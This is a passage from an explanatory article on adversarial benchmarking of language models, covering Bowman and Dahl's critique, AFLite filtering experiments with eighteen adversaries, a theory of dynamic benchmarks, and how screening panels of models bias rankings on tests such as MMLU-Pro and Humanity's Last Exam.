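In the talk he added that the scores themselves mean little. A model scores 0% on a test made only of its own failures, however good the model is. A person could also score 0% on a test built the same way, since everyone makes some mistakes and some debatable judgements. This objection doesn't apply to the model error rate, which also counts the attempts that the model got right.

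Bowman also worried that researchers who present low scores as a measure of overall ability end up "underclaiming", or describing systems as weaker than they are. Companies that see their systems working well may then stop listening to researchers' other warnings, and the field may start preparing too late for the effects of systems that work very well. He saw these risks even though underclaiming might seem harmless, or even useful for discouraging hasty deployment.

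### Different without being better

The argument comes from *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), which sets four requirements for a benchmark. A benchmark should test the full range of skills the task needs, have reliable labels, be able to detect real differences between models, and discourage harmful social bias. Bowman and Dahl agree with Dynabench's founders that the usual benchmarks fall short, but they argue that collecting a model's failures doesn't address the causes.

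Their first worry is that the test tends to leave out skills the adversary already handles well. In the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, for example, questions that fooled BERT were much less likely to begin with "when" than ordinary questions. A later model that was worse than BERT at dates would lose few marks for it on such a test.

Their second worry is that the method rewards models for being "different without being better". The test contains only questions that the adversary got wrong, so a new model can beat the adversary by making fewer errors or just by making different ones. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by pretraining a model on text that the adversary wasn't trained on, so that the two would share fewer mistakes.

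In an invented example, four models answer the same 1,000 ordinary questions. Model A gets 200 wrong, and those 200 become the adversarial test. Model B is exactly as accurate as A. Model C is an improved version of A, and model D is a weaker model of an unrelated design.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Score on all 1,000 | Score on A's 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
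| A, the adversary | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| B, equally good | 200 | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| C, an improved A | 150 | 130 | 85% | 35% |
| D, weaker and unrelated | 300 | 60 | 70% | 70% |

The worst model comes first, and the best comes third. If the test had used B's failures instead, B would have scored 0% and A 50%. The score on the adversarial test depends only on how many errors a model shares with the adversary:

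score = 1 − (errors shared with the adversary / the adversary's errors)

Real adversarial tests are less extreme because a retrained copy of a model doesn't repeat all of the original's errors, as the RoBERTa runs in *Beat the AI* showed.

### Eighteen adversaries

Measuring how much the choice of adversary matters requires many test sets that differ only in the adversary. Paying people to write a new set against each of 18 models would be expensive, so Phang and colleagues, a team that included Bowman, mostly used automatic filtering instead.

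Their method, AFLite, removes easy examples from an existing dataset. The adversary first turns each example into a list of numbers. The program then trains 64 simple classifiers on different random parts of the training data, using only these numbers. If at least 75% of the classifiers label an example correctly, the program discards it. It repeats this on the remaining examples until few qualify for removal. Phang and colleagues changed the method slightly so that the classifiers never trained on the test examples they were filtering.

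The team applied AFLite to two NLI datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and to two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The 18 models had from about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model served once as the adversary, and the team tested fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

Filtering with stronger adversary models produced harder tests. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

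The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary, especially on the NLI sets. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering may favour some models over others, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that the models are partly guessing. When all 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky guesses can move one up several places.

Almost every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Guessing can't easily explain this, because random reshuffling would lower a model near the top but tend to raise one near the bottom.

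Annotators' average agreement on MNLI fell from 88.5% for the full set to 87.2% after filtering with the weakest model and 73.2% after filtering with the strongest. The lowest possible figure is 60%, because the dataset includes only examples on which at least three of five annotators agreed. So comparisons between models depended heavily on labels that annotators disputed.

For the workshop version of the study, Phang and colleagues added TextFooler, a program that replaces words in an example with near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. The altered text is supposed to keep its meaning, so a person would still give the original label. Unlike AFLite, which selects from existing examples, TextFooler creates new ones. The team reports that TextFooler also made tests harder and left rankings sensitive to the choice of adversary, but the workshop version is a one-page abstract with no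 separate figures for TextFooler.

There is less evidence on questions written by people, which were the workshop's subject. Phang and colleagues trained models on ordinary data and tested them on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. Both sets were hard for every model. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool versions of RoBERTa-Large, most models scored near chance. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance because it repeated the errors that got the questions included in the test.

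The order of the other models changed less than it had under filtering, and stronger models still tended to score higher. However, only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for human writers, and neither was among the strongest. Phang and colleagues therefore write that their findings "do not preclude the viability of adversarial dataset creation for evaluation purposes". Bowman goes further in his abstract, calling it "essentially impossible" to build a usable fixed benchmark this way. The experiments show that test sets written by people penalize the adversary, but not yet that they broadly change the ranking.

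### One ELECTRA model grading others

The contest planned to use questions written against SynQA, an ELECTRA-Large model, to grade other ELECTRA-Large models in Track 2. Bowman's objection seems to apply most strongly here, since the models under test would closely resemble the adversary.

But the resemblance matters less when every entrant has it. Each team's models would start from the same pretrained network and use the same training settings, so any weakness inherited from ELECTRA would lower all the scores. Track 2 only had to rank the teams, and changing every score by the same amount would not change the winner.

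The teams' training data could still make some models more like SynQA than others. A team that used the same sources as SynQA's makers might train a model with many of SynQA's weaknesses, while a team with unusual data might train one with different weaknesses and score higher without having better data. The effect may have been small, because SynQA had far more training data than any Track 2 model would. The organisers could have checked for it by scoring the teams separately on the questions that had fooled SynQA and the ones that had not. A team that led only on the questions that had fooled SynQA might have done so because its model was less like SynQA, not because its data was better.

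Track 3, for better models, never ran, but it would have had this problem in full. An entrant using ELECTRA would have shared more errors with the adversary than an equally good entrant using DeBERTa. Track 1 avoided the problem entirely because it ranked people and gave every team the same adversary.

### Changing the adversary each round

Supporters of dynamic collection planned to retrain the model after each round, so they never intended to keep a single adversary. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out how much this can achieve under generous assumptions. It assumes that writers find every kind of error the current model makes, and that developers always reduce the error rate to some small level, ε, on whatever data they have. The final system takes a majority vote among the models from all the rounds.

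Suppose ε is 1% and the original data represents the task well. The first model is wrong on 1% of cases. The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half cases the first model got wrong. It may get 1% of this mixture wrong, which could be up to 2% of either half. The two models are therefore wrong on the same cases at most 2% of 1% of the time, or 0.02%.

The third model trains on equal parts of the original data, the first model's errors and the second model's errors. By the same reasoning, it is wrong together with the first model on at most 0.03% of examples, and with the second on at most 0.06%. A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two of them are, so its error rate is at most 0.11%, about a ninth of the original rate. In general, three rounds reduce the error rate from ε to a constant multiple of ε².

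After that, progress can stop. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case the error never falls below ε²/8, no matter how many rounds follow or how the developers weight the data and the votes. This happens because later models can forget how to answer questions that earlier models had learned. After ten rounds, each batch of old errors makes up only about a tenth of the training data, so a model with an overall error of 1% could get a tenth of any one batch wrong.

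Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. No model can predict a random label, so writers keep "finding" the same mislabelled examples. If these are more common than the errors developers would otherwise leave, they eventually make up a substantial part of the data. This theoretical result matches the simple arithmetic for wrong answer keys.

In a more elaborate design, organisers run three rounds, combine the resulting models by a vote and attack the combination, doing this three times in all. The nine rounds guarantee a lower error, of the order of ε³, but Shirali and colleagues warn that such a project would be much harder to run.

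The researchers also simulated the simple design on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept only examples that a first model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. They then gave more weight to the examples each model got wrong, instead of asking people for new ones. The error levelled off above zero on both datasets.

In the twenty-round study by Wallace and colleagues, adversarial data went on helping well after the third round. This is consistent with the theory, which doesn't guarantee further progress but doesn't rule it out. The theory also concerns a vote among all the models, whereas Wallace and colleagues trained single models on the accumulated data. And a practical project could start so far from the limit that twenty rounds would not reach it.

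The theory concerns whether a benchmark leads to better models, not whether it ranks them fairly. Introducing new adversaries spreads the ranking problem over the model families used as adversaries but doesn't remove it, as RoBERTa-Large's low scores on two rounds of Adversarial NLI illustrate. Because organisers usually pick the best model available, the penalty falls mainly on the leading designs of the day, and a new model of a different design can look like a breakthrough because it avoids that penalty.

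### Using many models at once

Kiela and colleagues had suggested using several adversaries together. Makers of recent benchmarks often do this, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did for *Humanity's Last Exam*. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of hard questions with answers such as a number or a polynomial, is more lenient than the exam. Contributors could submit a question if at most three of five current models solved it. The guidelines also excluded questions that models fail for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number.

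In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Justin Li (2026) worked out how such a rule affects the models used to apply it. Suppose a panel has four models and keeps a question if fewer than half of them solve it. Model A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three succeeds. In that case, the question is kept if A fails, because only one model has solved it, and dropped if A succeeds, because two have.

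Taking part in screening can therefore never raise a model's score on the questions kept, provided the same answers are used for screening and scoring. This also holds for the Leipzig rule, where a model's result decides whether a question is kept if exactly three of the other four models succeed. For most short-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam, every screening model had to fail, so those models would score zero on them if their original answers counted. Newer models that were not used for screening avoid this direct penalty, although errors in the exam's answer key can still affect their scores.

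Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from stored results on two tests, BigCodeBench (programming tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge). For each panel, he compared a model's score on the questions kept when its vote was counted with its score on the questions kept when its vote was left out.

| Test | Models on the panel | Penalty for a panel member, in percentage points |
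|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 |

A penalty of four to six points could easily decide a close contest. Using a large panel of models shrinks the penalty, but Humanity's Last Exam and the Leipzig project each used only a few.

Changing the prompt format removes only part of the disadvantage. When panels of eight models screened BigCodeBench tasks in one format and Li scored the models in another, panel members still lost 1.24 points. Models related to panel members lost less. When Li filled half of an eight-model panel with models from one line, such as Qwen or Llama, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower on average than they did with a more varied panel of similar strength. This supports Bowman's claim that a test can disadvantage models for resembling the adversary, but the effect is small.

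These results also come from filtering existing questions. A person who studies how one model behaves can write questions that deliberately exploit that behavior, as both contest teams did, so related models may be at a larger disadvantage on test sets that people write than on filtered ones.

### Did screening change the published rankings?

Li also looked for changes in model rankings on existing benchmarks. The first step in building MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was to remove questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Five of the eight have stored results on the original questions. On the remaining questions, these five did 1.68 points worse than other models of similar overall ability. Their results ranged from a 5.36-point deficit for Llama-2-13b to a small advantage for Yi-6B.

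Among models that scored at least 30%, where guessing gives 25%, the ranking was nearly the same on the full set and on the surviving questions. Only 7 of 595 pairs swapped places, no more than chance would produce. Across all the models, five used for screening and 70 unrelated, 261 of 2,775 pairs swapped, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same size. The extra swaps occurred because many of the weaker models were close to guessing on the harder questions. Phang and colleagues had suspected the same cause for some of the disorder in their own rankings.

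When Li added models derived from the screening models, 36 pairs of models reversed order by more than chance could explain. In all 36, the model that lost ground was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, the family that supplied four of the eight screening models. The makers of MMLU-Pro also reviewed the questions after the screening, so Li can't attribute the reversals to the choice of screening models alone.

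He found no clear reversals on BigCodeBench-Hard, which was also screened against a panel of models. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 swapped order, which is within the range for random selections of questions. Screening against several models therefore seems to leave the order of capable models mostly intact. Someone comparing two closely ranked models should still check whether either of them, or a closely related model, was used to choose the questions.

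*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports a less direct check on an automatically generated test of social bias, which keeps only questions that score above a minimum. Raising that minimum from 1.25 to 3 barely changed the ranking of models. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on how strict the selection is, but it doesn't show what would happen if different models selected the questions.

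Screening can also favour the models that take part in it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refuse to answer. Refusing is the safe response, so the rule selects questions to which some of these families responded safely. To check for bias, its makers compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. They reasoned that a systematic bias would put all five families ahead of the outsiders. But a family could gain from the screening and still score lower than the outsiders because its models are less safe. Li's method of swapping one panel member for another avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself.

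### Mixing in ordinary questions

Another response is to add questions written without trying to fool a model. Kiela and colleagues recommended this for Dynabench, and Fireworks mention it in their contest paper as a possible remedy for relying too heavily on one model.

In the invented example, it takes many ordinary questions to rank the models sensibly. If the organisers add 200 ordinary questions to the 200 adversarial ones, the weakest model, D, still comes first with 70%. B overtakes D once there are more than 400 ordinary questions, and C, the best model, takes the lead only after 600. The adversary needs more than 1,400 to pass D. It never catches B, which does equally well on ordinary questions, because it always has 100 fewer correct answers. Reporting scores on the two parts separately is simpler and lets readers see which part produced a model's lead.

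Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose correcting the score instead. They group questions by difficulty, measured by how often a range of models get them wrong, and calculate accuracy in each group. Then

overall score = Σ (share of questions at a given difficulty) × (accuracy at that difficulty)

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. It scores 82% on a test with 80% easy questions and 66% on a test with 40% easy questions. Anyone who knows the two accuracies and the first test's mix of easy and hard questions can convert the second score back into the first. The team used this approach in its image recognition experiments to separate the effect of a harder test from real changes in the model.

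The correction works only if the hard questions in the test are typical of hard questions in general. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when people build or select the questions in some special way. Writing questions against one model is a clear example. That model fails every question in the set, including those that most other models find easy, so reweighting by general difficulty cannot recover its true score.

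AdvScore, the measure from *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, has a similar limit. It can show when a dataset stops being harder for models than for people, but a dataset that is still harder for models can favour one model over another.

### Reading the results as a list of failures

Bowman did not object to using adversarial questions to learn what a model gets wrong. He suggested building a separate test that properly covers the kinds of error they reveal. The contest papers suit this purpose well. Longhorns' strategies could become sections of a new test, for which writers would prepare questions about dates or ambiguous pronouns without seeing any model's answers. It would then matter much less whether the original questions are too unnatural to count.

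Live comparison also avoids most of his criticism. Bowman and Dahl would accept contests that measure how hard it is to write valid questions that fool each of several systems. Each model is then tested on questions aimed at its own weaknesses rather than another model's. The SynQA study made a comparison of this kind by randomly assigning crowdworkers to four models. But the comparison covers only the models present. To add a new one, the organisers have to recruit writers again, and these may be more skilled or more patient than the first group.

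For fixed tests, Bowman recommended a slow process in which researchers decide which skills and subjects matter, hire careful people to write a representative sample, and check every example thoroughly. He argued that such tests can be small because pretrained models no longer need a large training set alongside the test.

However, small tests work only if they are hard. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Half a million examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about speed. Adversarial collection is attractive because it avoids paying for questions that every model gets right.

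One of Bowman's suggestions keeps some of that advantage without using a model as the adversary. For QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, writers tried to produce questions that careful readers could answer but people who only had time to skim could not. The questions are hard for a reason connected with the task, and no model starts with a score of zero.
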